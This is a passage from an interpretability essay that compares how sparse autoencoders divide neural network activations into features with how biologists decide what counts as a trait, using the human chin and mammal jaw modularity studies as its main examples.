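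Gerasimov and colleagues also looked at what the unstable latents have in common. They trained 96 SAEs on a layer of GPT-2 and found that 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations. The unstable ones were active less often, and their labels more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. But the unstable latents of different runs lay largely in the same region of the activation space, as if each run had divided that region differently.

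The researchers reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a latent in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. A plane has two dimensions, so many different sets of directions can describe the activations in it.

Curved features would have a similar effect. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can represent a curve, such as the circle of weekdays, with latents that each cover a stretch of it. Another SAE can divide the curve at different points and represent it equally well. When Bhalla and colleagues moved a model's activations along such a curve, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. In such cases the whole curve is a better candidate for one feature than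 any of the latents that cover it.

Sometimes the data do not determine a single set of features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Autoencoders trained from different seeds might then learn different features, or they might all learn the same combination of the two.

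### Labels for random networks

Latents that appear in only one run can still have convincing descriptions. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The description of this latent predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1, but the latent matched with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. For the larger models, the labels often scored about as well as labels for trained models. The scores fell to about chance only in a control experiment that replaced each word's input to a trained model with fresh noise, so that the same word no longer produced the same numbers. Language is full of patterns,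 and even a random network preserves some of them. A latent that responds to one word is therefore easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned to do anything with that word.

In the trained models, latents became less tied to particular words in later layers, while in the random models they stayed closely tied to single words, a difference that an average label score doesn't capture.

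Randomness in the SAE also has surprisingly little effect on the scores. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose latents had to stay close to random starting directions, with a similarity of at least 0.8. Their labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. These SAEs were also nearly as good at detecting concepts such as sentiment, and just as good for editing one fact about a city without changing others. SAEs whose directions were completely fixed reconstructed the model's activations much less accurately, so training the directions matters. But high scores on the usual tests are only weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

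Korznikov and colleagues used the easier kind of label test, in which the inactive passages are chosen at random. Harder tests might separate the two kinds of SAE better. For now, a good label is evidence that a latent follows a pattern in the text, but not that the network learned the pattern.

### Proposed repairs

Several new designs are meant to prevent splitting and absorption. A Matryoshka SAE has a dictionary made of nested parts, each trained to rebuild activations as well as it can without the latents outside it. If the smallest part contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent, the "starts with S" latent has to respond to "short", because no other latent in that part will. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest rates of splitting and absorption but rebuilt activations less accurately. Another design, OrtSAE, penalises latents for having similar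 directions.

Jin and colleagues' own fix for absorption adds a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. For two latents with similar directions, it takes the square root of the sum of each latent's squared strengths, then adds the two results. Suppose a batch has 100 words starting with S, one of which is "short", and every strength is 1 when there is no absorption. The ordinary penalty adds up the strengths, giving 100 + 1 = 101. If the "short" latent absorbs its one case, its strength rises to √2 and the total falls to 99 + √2 ≈ 100.41, so the ordinary penalty favours absorption. The new penalty is √100 + √1 = 11 without absorption and √99 + √2 ≈ 11.36 with it, so it favours keeping the general latent active on all 100 words. This is guaranteed only when the general feature is much more common or stronger than what the specific one adds, which was true of 88% of the absorption cases they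 checked.

Other methods aim directly to make SAEs more stable across training runs. A standard encoder estimates the strengths of all its latents in a single step, often poorly. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replace the encoder with a procedure that works out the best strengths for each input separately. Compared with the average of six existing designs, the dictionaries from different runs agreed 17.6% better and the strengths agreed 35.9% better. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) constrains the SAE's weights to try to make its latents more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it was nearly as accurate as an ordinary SAE.

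Leask and colleagues instead suggest giving up on a single correct dictionary and trying several sizes to see which suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide the activation space, not as a list of the features a model really uses. This is a sensible response to splitting, since some tasks need a latent for mathematics and others need one for algebra. But it is a poor response to absorption, because somebody who relies on a latent to detect deception needs to know that it activates on every kind of lie, whatever the size of the dictionary.

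### The case for a single set

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs could find different features even if a network had one definite set. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most *K* directions from a fixed dictionary, and that the directions are distinct enough for us to recover their strengths. They prove that, if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly using fewer than *K* directions each, and any smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least 2*K*.

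The theorem requires feature strengths to vary, so it is compatible with the arithmetic that favours compounds. If redness and cubeness always have strength 1, one latent covers every red cube. If their strengths vary freely, each compound latent covers only one ratio of redness to cubeness, and no finite number of compounds can cover every ratio exactly. So whether the theorem applies to a real network depends partly on how independently its features vary in strength.

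Peng and colleagues also prove that an SAE too small to hold every feature should still find the most common ones if its sparsity is suitable. They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins one word for the pair, which saves effort until the person wants to mention a tree on its own. If the theory is right, larger SAEs should mostly keep the latents of smaller ones and add rarer features. General latents lost to splitting should also return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both general and specific latents.

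To test this, the researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Some general categories did become harder to find as the number of latents grew, and then easier again.

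These results are hard to explain if an SAE's latents are only products of its size or its training text. They leave doubt about the other 30%, and embedding models may differ from the layers of a model that generates text. The test of general and specific latents used existing human hierarchies, such as geography and biological species, so it shows that large SAEs can find human categories at several levels. A network might also have categories that humans don't use.

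### Is a more stable result truer?

An SAE can be stable for reasons that have little to do with the network. Paulo and Belrose learned that Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, used the same seed throughout, so its SAEs may agree partly because they started from the same place. A method that always returned a layer's neurons would be perfectly stable, but we would learn nothing new from it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of latents were stable in an SAE with a penalty on total strength, against 52% in a TopK SAE with a similar number of active latents. However, the SAE with the penalty captured less of the variation in the activations (83% against 89%).

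Changing the seed also doesn't remove a bias in the objective. In the layer that represents coloured eggs and cubes, the four object latents give the lowest penalty whatever the seed. If a hundred SAEs all learned those four latents, their features would match perfectly but still misdescribe a network that uses colour and shape separately.

Researchers need artificial data, where the true features are known, to check directly whether more stable dictionaries are more accurate. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the methods whose dictionaries agreed most between runs also came closest to the true features, with a correlation of 0.90. But SAEs can miss most features even on artificial data that suits them. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. Three of the four SAE designs found only 7–9% of the features,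 although their reconstructions captured 71% of the variance. In both studies, the features were separate directions that occurred independently. The correlation may not hold for features that form hierarchies or curves, because the training objective can then produce the same error in every run.

Stability is still better evidence than a good label. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most stable latents disappeared, but labels could still score highly. Stability therefore reflects something the network learned in training. It is stronger evidence when the SAEs differ in size, data and design as well as seed, because fewer shared biases could explain the agreement.

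Researchers can also make the features more definite by changing the network. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers fine-tune a language model around a fixed SAE, so that the model's activations become sparse combinations of the SAE's directions. Each activation then has a unique description, and the model performs nearly as well as before. The way the SAE divides activations into features matches the network better after this training, but only because the researchers trained the network to fit it.

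## How do biologists tell a real part of an organism from a convenient description?

When SAEs trained in different ways produce the same result, it probably reflects something in the network, but we still don't know whether that something is one feature. Biologists have a similar problem even with structures everyone can see. They have argued for decades over whether the human chin is a part of the body in its own right or only a side effect of how other parts grow.

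### Characters and their states

Biologists use the word "character", or "trait", for a part or property of an organism that they treat as a unit. A character's states are the forms it takes in different individuals. The eye, for example, is a character, and blue, green and brown are among its states. A blue-eyed child of brown-eyed parents has the same character as the parents, in a different state.

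The distinction between characters and their states affects how many features we count. In the layer that represents coloured eggs and cubes, red and blue move the activation in opposite directions along one line. By analogy with eyes, red and blue are two states of a single character, colour, so an SAE with a separate latent for each treats states as characters. The analogy is loose because biologists compare states across individuals, while a single network changes state from one input to the next.

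Many biologists have asked what makes structures in two organisms, such as a human arm and a bat's wing, the same character. In *Typology now*, Brigandt argues that we should also ask what makes two structures in one organism different characters. The corresponding questions about neural networks are when two networks have the same feature and when one network has two features rather than one.

Brigandt counts two structures within a single organism as different characters if each can vary largely independently of the other. If noses can become longer over the generations while ears stay much the same, noses and ears are different characters. He accepts that independence is a matter of degree and that we can't always divide an organism neatly. But many parts are independent enough that nineteenth-century anatomists could already tell them apart.

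### Four accounts of the chin

Humans are the only primates whose lower jaw has a bony projection that extends beyond the lower teeth. This projection, the chin, has been one of the defining traits of our species since its first anatomical description. Meneganzin, Ramsey and DiFrisco (2024), in *What is a trait?*, found four different accounts of what a chin is.

The most familiar definition of a chin is a lump of bone at the front of the jaw. This definition is easy to apply but gives some odd results. Anatomists have described "incipient chins" in some Neanderthals and something like a chin in elephants, while some living people would not have one because their jaws project only slightly.

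Schwartz and Tattersall define the chin more strictly, as a raised, upside-down T with a ridge down the middle of the jaw, a triangular base and a hollow on each side of the ridge. They argue that only modern humans have the whole pattern, and that it is present in the fetus from at least the fifth month.

Other researchers measure the angle between the plane of the tooth-bearing part of the jaw and a line down the front of the jaw, and they treat anything above 90 degrees as a sign of a chin. The angle doesn't capture the details of the T, but it varies continuously, so researchers can use it to follow gradual change through the fossil record.

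The last account concerns how the chin forms. After the first milk teeth appear, the body starts to remove bone from the front of the upper part of the jaw, which holds the teeth. This pattern is unique to modern humans. The base of the jaw stays stable, so it ends up sticking out. According to this account, the chin is a by-product of growth in two regions, not a region with its own growth process.

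### "The chin does not exist"

The geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote in 1978 that "in an evolutionary sense the chin does not exist", and called it a "mental construct rather than a unit in evolution". A year later, he and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used the chin as an example of a mistake they thought their colleagues often made when they divided an organism into pieces and then looked for the advantage each piece gave. They compared by-products like the chin to spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces left over where arches meet, whether or not anyone has a use for them.

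Lewontin accepted that there is a lump of bone at the front of the jaw. As Meneganzin and colleagues interpret him, he meant that biologists are not justified in treating it as a unit that evolves separately, and that they should study the growth of the whole jaw and its teeth instead.

His claim can therefore be tested against evidence about how the jaw develops. Schwartz and Tattersall agree that a real part must develop somewhat independently, but they think the upside-down T does, because it forms early and does not depend on the size of the surrounding bump. More recent scans of human fetuses suggest that the T develops together with the tongue, the muscles around it and the space at the back of the throat. That would count against its independence, although other researchers interpret the scans differently.

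Other biologists have tried to show that the chin is a real trait by finding a use for it. One proposal is that it helps the jaw withstand chewing, but the extra bone is not well placed for this, and cooked food is fairly soft. Another is that chins attract mates. Men's chins do tend to protrude more than women's, but mate choice could have affected the shape of chins without being the reason we have them. A third proposal, that the chin supports the jaw against the pull of the tongue in speech, is not generally accepted either.

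### What did selection act on?

In *Is the human chin a spandrel?* (2026), von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues tested whether natural selection had acted directly on the chin region. They took 46 measurements on each of 532 skulls with matching lower jaws, from 15 species and subspecies of apes, including humans. Using the apes' family tree, they estimated the same measurements for extinct ancestors. They compared the change along each branch with the change expected from genetic drift, which is random change without selection. On their scale, drift alone would give a score of about 46 on average. The branch leading to humans from our last common ancestor with chimpanzees scored 120, which is strong evidence of selection somewhere in the skull and jaw.

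Finding out which measurements selection had favoured was harder, because parts of the skull tend to change together. The researchers used the formula

$$\beta=W^{-1}\Delta z,$$

where Δ*z* lists how much each measurement changed and *W* records how the measurements vary together within groups. The result, β, estimates the selection on each measurement after allowing for the others.

Suppose two measurements, A and B, each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so individuals with a large A usually have a large B. Selection favours a smaller A, with a strength of −1, and a larger B, with a strength of 0.5. A then changes by −1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.6, and B by 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.3. B shrinks even though selection favours a larger B, because selection for a smaller A reduces B by more. Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues call this indirect selection.

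Nine of the researchers' measurements concerned the chin region. Three showed direct selection, meaning they changed in the direction selection favoured: the height of the jaw at the midline, the length of its tooth-bearing part, and the distance from the bottom of the midline to a small opening in the side of the jaw. Three others showed no significant selection, and the last three showed indirect selection. The researchers concluded that the chin is largely a by-product of selection for smaller front teeth and of changes in the skull that accompanied upright walking.

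However, the researchers had to choose which distances to measure before they could count how many were under selection. They acknowledge that the nine distances cover more than the chin itself, because they needed distances they could measure in every ape. The distances also overlap. Five of them end at the same point, on a shelf of bone on the inner side of the jaw, and none of those five showed direct selection. Three of the other four did. The figure of three out of nine therefore partly reflects how many distances the researchers measured to that one point.

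The choice can also change the result for a single measurement. In the example above, somebody who measured only B would see it shrink and conclude that selection favoured a smaller B, when it actually favoured a larger one. The study's breadth is a strength because measuring the whole skull makes this kind of error less likely. But its method takes the list of measurements as given and can't show that any of them is a natural unit.

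A structure that began as a by-product may still be a unit now. Meneganzin and colleagues point out that selection can later act on the by-product, or spandrel, itself. The new results support Lewontin's view of how the chin arose more than his claim that it does not exist.

### Description, detection and justification

Meneganzin and colleagues think the debate about the chin has mixed up three tasks. Description specifies which part or property we mean. Detection is how we find or measure it. Justification gives the grounds for treating it as a real biological unit. Biologists can start with any of the three, and progress on one often leads them to revise the others.

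This is why the four accounts of the chin differ in kind. The lump and the upside-down T are different descriptions of it. The angle is mainly a way to measure how far the lump projects. Those who regard the chin as a by-product accept that it is the lump, but deny that anything justifies treating the lump as a separate trait.

A measurement can also become a trait worth studying in its own right. The angle of the jaw began to increase in early *Australopithecus*, extinct relatives of ours that lived millions of years before modern humans, so it has a longer history than the chin that distinguishes our species. Sometimes a measurement replaces the original description. Biologists used to describe animal calls by ear, but they can now compare them with acoustic measurements, some of which detect differences that people can't hear.

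Meneganzin and colleagues use an argument about temperature to reject operationalism, the view that a trait is nothing more than what we measure. Some thermometers contain a metal strip that bends as it warms. If "temperature" just meant how far the strip bends, we could not ask whether the strip measured temperature well, because it would be right by definition. Similarly, we can ask whether the angle is a good measure of the chin only if we have some other idea of what a chin is. They recommend keeping the trait separate from the measurement if we have independent reason to think that the trait matters biologically, or evidence that the measurement captures only part of it.

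Meneganzin and colleagues' three steps also apply to a labelled SAE latent. For the latent that responds to words starting with S but misses "short", the label "starts with S" describes something the model may represent, and the latent's activation is a way of detecting it. If we separate the feature from the way we detect it, we can ask how well the latent detects the feature, and we find that it misses at least one word. If we instead define the feature as whatever the latent responds to, missing "short" is not an error, and the model has a feature for words that start with S, except "short".

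Calling an initial S one feature requires evidence that the model itself processes it as a unit. The experiments on "short" provide some, because the model appears to use the same direction to spell "short" and other S words. They do not show whether that direction is a separate feature or part of a larger one for first letters in general.

Biologists usually see a part before they measure it, as anatomists saw the chin long before anyone proposed measuring its angle. With an SAE, researchers usually start with a detector and then look for a description to go with it. Because they had no independent idea of the feature beforehand, they can more easily mistake the latent for the feature.

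### Functional, descriptive and developmental approaches

In *Character individuation*, DiFrisco (2025) distinguishes functional, descriptive and developmental ways to justify treating something as a unit. He argues that they are not equivalent and that different scientific tasks may call for different ones.

A descriptive approach picks out parts by their observable features. Most research starts this way, but Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, objects that an organism is continuous, and that appearances alone show only which of its features stand out to humans. Descriptions can also be too narrow. If we defined flight by the mechanics of birds' bodies, we would have to say that bats and bees don't fly.

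A functional approach picks out traits by their effects on survival and reproduction, since natural selection can act only on differences in those. DiFrisco and Ramsey (2023), in *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation*, argue that this produces far too many traits. They describe experiments in which Weber bred flies to change the shape of a seemingly arbitrary patch of the wing, smaller than 0.2 millimetres. The patch changed over the generations while the rest of the wing mostly stayed the same. If responding to selection is enough to make something a trait, a wing contains a huge number of traits, many of which overlap.

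Counting only the traits that selection has shaped would shorten the list. But biologists have long debated whether most traits are adaptations, meaning roughly that they exist because of selection, and this way of counting would make the answer yes by definition. DiFrisco and Ramsey therefore insist that the way we identify traits must not depend on the answer to the question we want to use them to study. Interpretability researchers need a similar rule, because if they define features as whatever an SAE finds, they can't use those features to test whether SAEs find features.

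A developmental approach identifies parts by the processes that form them. In *Development and natural kinds*, Nathan and Borghini argue that form, function and evolutionary history together are sometimes not enough to settle what the traits are, and that development can supply what is missing. This approach tends to give fewer traits than a functional one. For example, if many genes work together as a network to build a structure, a developmental biologist may count one trait where someone who looked at each gene's effects separately would count several.

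The chin shows how the three criteria can disagree. By appearance, it is one part. If it forms only because two other regions grow differently, it is not a part in the developmental sense. It is a part in the functional sense if selection can act on it separately from the rest of the jaw. Such disagreements arise partly because selection depends on what a structure does, regardless of how it forms, and one growth process can affect several structures with different functions.

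The same problem arises for traits that nobody can see. According to some theories, experiences evolved to feel pleasant or unpleasant because this helps animals choose what to do. Mikhalevich points out that, even if this is correct, it shows that consciousness is an adaptation only if consciousness and pleasantness belong to the same trait. If they are separate traits, consciousness could be a by-product. *Individuating Cognitive Characters* (2024) applies the biological idea of a character to mental abilities, such as the scrub jay's memory for particular events, so that they are no longer defined by their human versions.

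These approaches have rough counterparts in interpretability. Labels describe a feature, its effects on the model's output are something like its function, and training is something like its development. The comparison with function is the weakest, because a feature's effect on an output does not contribute to survival or reproduction. The three approaches may also divide a network in different ways, as they do a jaw.

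### Can the purpose settle the matter?

Biologists may not need a single answer. In *Bodily Parts in the Structure-Function Dialectic*, Brigandt argues that what counts as a part depends on what scientists are trying to explain or classify. For example, developmental biologists divide an embryo's growth into standard stages. This helps them study how a typical embryo develops, but it hides the differences between individuals that evolutionary biologists need to see. Brigandt thinks organisms are too complex for any one way of dividing them to capture everything that matters.

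What counts as part of a system depends on the question being asked, especially when the system has no visible edges. In a cell, molecules from many processes mix in the same space, so biologists count a molecule as part of a system if it contributes to the behaviour they want to explain, wherever it is. Someone who asks about a different behaviour may group the same molecules differently. A layer of a neural network is more like a cell than a jaw in this respect, because its parts have no visible edges either.

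The chin also supports pluralism. The upside-down T is useful for deciding whether a fossil belongs to our species, because only modern humans have it. Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues point out that this also makes it nearly useless for tracing how the chin evolved, since a trait that is present in us and absent in every other species leaves no gradual change to follow. The angle is better for tracing the chin's evolution but worse for identifying a modern human.

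Meneganzin and colleagues accept that what makes a good character depends on the research question, but they require the research to have a legitimate, non-arbitrary goal and the description to serve that goal. Being easy to measure is not enough. DiFrisco and Ramsey give "being south of the equator on Wednesdays" as an example of a property that is well defined but of no biological interest.

Researchers choose their goals, but whether a convenient description suits a goal depends on how the organism varies. Suppose we want to work out which fossil species are most closely related, and we count the ridge on the chin and the bump beneath it as two characters. If a single change in growth produces both, two species that share them have only one thing in common, and we have counted the same evidence twice.

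Meneganzin and colleagues propose independent variation as a standard that biologists with different goals can share. They recommend describing a larger trait if the supposed trait varies only along with it, or describing the supposed trait's pieces if they vary separately. They consider independent variation necessary to fully justify treating something as a trait, but not always sufficient, because something may be able to vary on its own even if selection has never acted on it as a unit.

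DiFrisco and Ramsey point out that this standard is hard to use for counting traits because independence comes in degrees. Even the tiny patches in the fly experiment have some independence, so any cut-off between what is a trait and what isn't could be arbitrary. Biologists may therefore be able to say that one way of dividing an organism is better than another, but not exactly how many parts the organism has.

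## Can one feature change while the others stay as they are?

Meneganzin and colleagues hope that biologists with different goals can agree to ask whether a supposed trait varies independently of other traits. The same test can be stated for a neural network. If colour and shape are two features, colour should be able to change while shape stays the same. A network's activations change with every input, researchers can alter them directly, and training changes the weights that produce them. It is harder to say which of these changes should count, because two features may be independent under one and closely tied under another.

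### Quasi-independence and pleiotropy

The idea comes from a puzzle about natural selection. Longer leg bones might help a zebra escape from lions, but they might also break more easily or take too much energy to grow. If every change in a zebra's legs upset something else, selection could hardly improve them. Yet fish, whales, seals and penguins have all evolved to swim well. Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, concluded that traits must have what he called quasi-independence. A trait can change in many ways, and at least some of them let selection act on it without altering other traits in ways that cancel the benefit. This is weaker than full independence, because most changes to a trait may still disturb others.

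The main obstacle to traits evolving independently is pleiotropy, in which one genetic change affects several traits. Lewontin gives the example of an enzyme that makes a poison harmless by turning it into a pigment. Selection favours the enzyme because it protects the animal from the poison, and the animal changes colour as a result. If every gene that affected colour also affected how the animal handled poison, and always in the same proportion, colour could never evolve separately.

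Eighteen years later, Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, distinguished variation from variability, which biologists often confuse. Variation is the existing differences among individuals. Variability is a trait's tendency to vary, which it can have even if all living individuals are alike, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water. Variability depends on how genetic changes affect the body, a relationship biologists call the genotype-phenotype map. Wagner and Altenberg call this map modular if each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function.

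One of their examples is the fruit-fly gene *eyeless*. When researchers activated it in the wrong places, the flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. These eyes had corneas, bristles, pigment and light-sensitive cells, and they responded electrically to light. The parts of each eye kept their usual relations to one another even though the eye's relation to the rest of the fly had changed.

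Computer scientists who try to evolve programs have found that variability also depends on how a program is written. In 1959 Friedberg changed program code at random, but the changes scrambled the programs' behaviour and left no useful variants to select. Koza later succeeded by swapping whole branches of programs. Two systems that behave alike can therefore differ greatly in how easily their parts can change. The philosopher Samir Okasha observed in 2018 that Wagner and Altenberg's conditions include quasi-independence but go beyond it.

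Brigandt counts an organism's characters by how it could vary. He draws on a mathematical theory that treats all the forms an organism could take as a space. The number of characters is the number of independent factors into which that space divides, and development determines the division. If this is right, the number of characters is a fact about how the organism could vary, and an investigator could get it wrong. By analogy, the number of features in a network would be the number of things about it that could change separately.

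### How much independence?

Few traits are completely independent, so biologists need to measure how far one trait can vary while another stays fixed. Armbruster, Pélabon and colleagues (2014), in *Integrated phenotypes*, describe a measure called conditional evolvability, which Hansen and colleagues designed to put a number on quasi-independence. Suppose two traits, *x* and *y*, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of *r*. If we know *y*, our best straight-line prediction of *x* is *ry*. The variance that this prediction leaves unexplained is

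$$\mathrm{Var}(x-ry)=1-2r^2+r^2=1-r^2.$$

If two traits *x* and *y* have a correlation of *r*, a fraction 1 − *r*² of the variation in *x* remains when *y* can't change. Hansen and Houle call this fraction the trait's autonomy. It is 0.64 at a correlation of 0.6, but only 0.19 at 0.9. If the variation is heritable, and selection favours a larger *x* but keeps *y* constant, then at a correlation of 0.9 *x* will evolve about a fifth as fast as it would if *y* were free to change.

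A trait's autonomy depends on which other traits we hold fixed. If *x* also has a correlation of 0.6 with a third trait that is unrelated to *y*, only 1 − 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.28 of the variation in *x* remains. A poor list of traits can bring this figure close to zero. For example, if we listed the left and right halves of the nose as separate traits, neither could vary much without the other. Both halves would fail the test, but it would be sensible to merge them into one trait.

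We can apply the same measure to the layer that represents coloured eggs and cubes. If the four kinds of object are equally common, colour and shape are uncorrelated, and each has an autonomy of 1. Exactly one of the four object latents is active for each picture, so any three determine the fourth, and each has an autonomy of 0. The programmer's two features therefore score higher than the four that an SAE's training objective favours, at least for this set of pictures.

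### Dividing the jaw

Biologists have often tested for independence in jaws. They mark points, called landmarks, on many jawbones and propose a way to divide the jaw into parts. They measure how closely the parts vary together, often with the RV coefficient, a version of the squared correlation that works for groups of landmarks. It is 0 if the groups are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. Because no natural cut-off marks parts as independent, biologists compare the coefficient for the proposed division with those for other divisions.

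Burgio, Baylac and colleagues (2012), in *Exploration of the Genetic Organization of Morphological Modularity on the Mouse Mandible*, studied 362 mice, mostly from 18 strains that each carried a little DNA from another species of mouse. Differences between strains accounted for over three-quarters of the variation in jaw shape, so most of the variation was probably genetic. The researchers put eight landmarks on the front of the jaw, which holds the teeth, and eight on the ramus, the upright part at the back where most of the chewing muscles attach.

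The RV coefficient between the two parts was 0.239. Of the 6,435 ways to divide 16 landmarks into two groups of eight, only 142 gave a value this low. Among the 94 divisions in which each group formed a connected region, four gave a value this low. The proposed division is therefore much better than most, but some others were at least as good. An earlier study of a different cross between mouse strains found that the separation between the two parts was a matter of degree. Burgio and colleagues thought their division was clearer, though they also found that changes in one part tended to accompany changes in the other.

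Renaud, Alibert and Auffray (2012), in *Modularity as a source of new morphological variation in the mandible*, divided each of the same bone's two regions further, making five parts in all. They compared two strains of mice whose jaws were about the same size overall. One strain had a larger molar region and a larger coronoid process, a projection at the top of the ramus. The other had a larger incisor region and a larger condylar process, the projection that forms the jaw joint. Measuring only the whole jaw would have missed these opposing differences. The divisions into two and five parts can both be right, because the smaller parts fit inside the larger ones.

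Contreras and Salinas (2025), in *Mandibular Shape Variation, Allometry and Modularity in Adult Mesocephalic Dogs*, tested three proposed divisions on 168 dog jaws. Each had a lower RV coefficient than any of its alternatives.

| Proposed division of the dog's jaw | RV coefficient | Alternatives compared |
|---|---|---|
| The hollow where a chewing muscle attaches, and the jaw's outline | 0.74 | 165 |
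| The ramus, and the body of the jaw | 0.81 | 13,934 |
| Three bony projections, and the rest of the jaw | 0.61 | 20 |

The three passes are weaker evidence than they may seem. Contreras and Salinas warn that values between 0.6 and 0.8 don't necessarily mean that the parts vary separately, and that some comparisons involved few alternatives. Among about twenty divisions, one picked at random would rank first about 5% of the time. The dogs' breeds and sexes were also unknown, so the jaws may vary together partly because the sample mixed different kinds of dog.

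Even with better data, all three divisions could pass the test, because each was compared only with its own set of alternatives and not with the other two. Passing shows that a boundary is better placed than most, which is enough to reject the view that any division would do, but it doesn't show that the boundary is the only good one. About 98% of the ways to divide the mouse landmarks scored worse than the one the researchers proposed, which leaves about 2% that did not. For the same reason, finding that an SAE's latents vary fairly independently doesn't rule out a rival dictionary. Researchers would have to compare the two dictionaries on the same activations.

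### What correlations can hide

Armbruster and colleagues warn that "underlying structure cannot be inferred from patterns of variation". Suppose an animal has to divide its food between growing and laying eggs. If all the animals find the same amount of food, those that grow more will lay fewer eggs. If some find ten times as much as others, the better-fed animals may grow more and lay more, so growth and egg-laying will be positively correlated even though the trade-off inside each animal is the same.

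A lack of correlation can also be misleading. In *Dalechampia* vines, the size of the gland that produces resin for bees has to suit the gland's distance from the part of the flower that receives pollen. Armbruster and colleagues report no detectable relationship between the two measurements within a single population, because the blossoms are too similar. The relationship appears only between populations and species whose blossoms differ widely in size.

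Traits can also go together in nature without sharing genes. Among cichlid fish, species that suck in their prey tend to have a different head shape from species that bite algae off rocks. DeLorenzo, DeBrock and colleagues (2022), in *Morphometric and Genetic Description of Trophic Adaptations in Cichlid Fishes*, crossed a sucking species with a biting one and studied 447 second-generation hybrids. The traits mostly traced to different stretches of DNA and did not vary together. In the wild, the demands of feeding seem to keep the traits together more than shared genes do.

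SAEs are open to the same kind of error because they learn from the activations that a particular set of inputs produces. Suppose 95% of our pictures are red cubes or blue eggs. Colour and shape then have a correlation of 0.9, and the autonomy of each falls from 1 to 0.19. If we switch to a set with equal numbers of all four objects, both autonomies return to 1 even though the network hasn't changed, because the correlation came from the pictures. The latent for "short" absorbed part of "starts with S" for a similar reason.

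An SAE, however, uses more information than a table of correlations contains. It has to reconstruct every activation, including those for the occasional red egg, and Peng and colleagues' theorem shows that sparsity can identify the right directions if features occur in varied enough combinations. The danger is greatest for features that almost always occur together in the data. Researchers can reduce it by writing or drawing inputs that contain one feature without the other.

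Armbruster and colleagues also point out that studying independence is partly circular. We have to choose the traits before we can measure how independent they are, but we wouldn't recognise something as a trait unless it already seemed somewhat independent. They show how much the choice matters using the example of flowers in which the stalk of the male part has fused with the female part. If we include the fused section when we measure the male part, the two parts appear to vary more closely together than they would in an unfused flower. If we leave it out, they may appear to vary less closely, even though they are physically joined.

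This circularity doesn't have to invalidate the test if the measurements are finer than the parts in question. For example, researchers can group the 16 landmarks on a mouse's jaw in many ways, compare the groupings and revise the list of parts, without treating each landmark as a part. A layer's neurons are a less neutral starting point, because rotating the layer can change which numbers vary together. A fair test for networks would therefore have to consider every rotation.

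### Which changes count in a network?

Biologists focus on heritable variation because evolution can build only on differences that organisms pass on. Applying their test to a network requires a counterpart to inheritance, and we can argue for any particular counterpart only by analogy.

Variation across inputs is the easiest kind to observe, but it resembles the changes in an animal from one moment to the next. A dog's heart rate and breathing rate rise together whenever it runs, and this doesn't show that its heart and lungs can't evolve separately. Intervening directly on an activation is more like stimulating one of the animal's nerves. It can reveal how the parts work together, but it doesn't change how the network processes the next input.

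Changes to the weights are the closest counterpart to heritable variation. They persist across inputs, they are copied along with the network, and the network acquired its features through them. The genotype-phenotype map then corresponds to how changes to the weights alter what the network computes, and pleiotropy corresponds to a single change to the weights that alters several features.

The analogy is imperfect because mutations occur without regard to whether they will help, whereas training makes changes calculated to reduce the network's errors. A single training step can also adjust almost every weight, while a mutation usually alters one gene. A network's variability therefore depends on the training method and data as well as on the network, so we should ask whether two features are independent under a particular way of changing the weights. Lewontin's definition also lets us ask,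 more leniently, whether any way of changing the weights would alter one feature without altering the other.

### Features that will not split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, test whether a candidate feature with two or more dimensions is really two smaller features. They call it reducible if some rotation of its axes splits it into two features that vary independently across inputs, or into two that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be an example of independent features. Dog breeds would be an example of features that never occur together, if each breed had its own axis. If no rotation splits the candidate in either way, it is irreducible.

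Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers use two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that one part gives about the other under any rotation:

$$S(\mathbf{f})=\min I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}),$$

where **a** and **b** are the two parts and *I* is their mutual information, which is zero if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to a single straight line, if the feature has two dimensions. An irreducible feature has a high separability index, despite the name, and a low mixture index.

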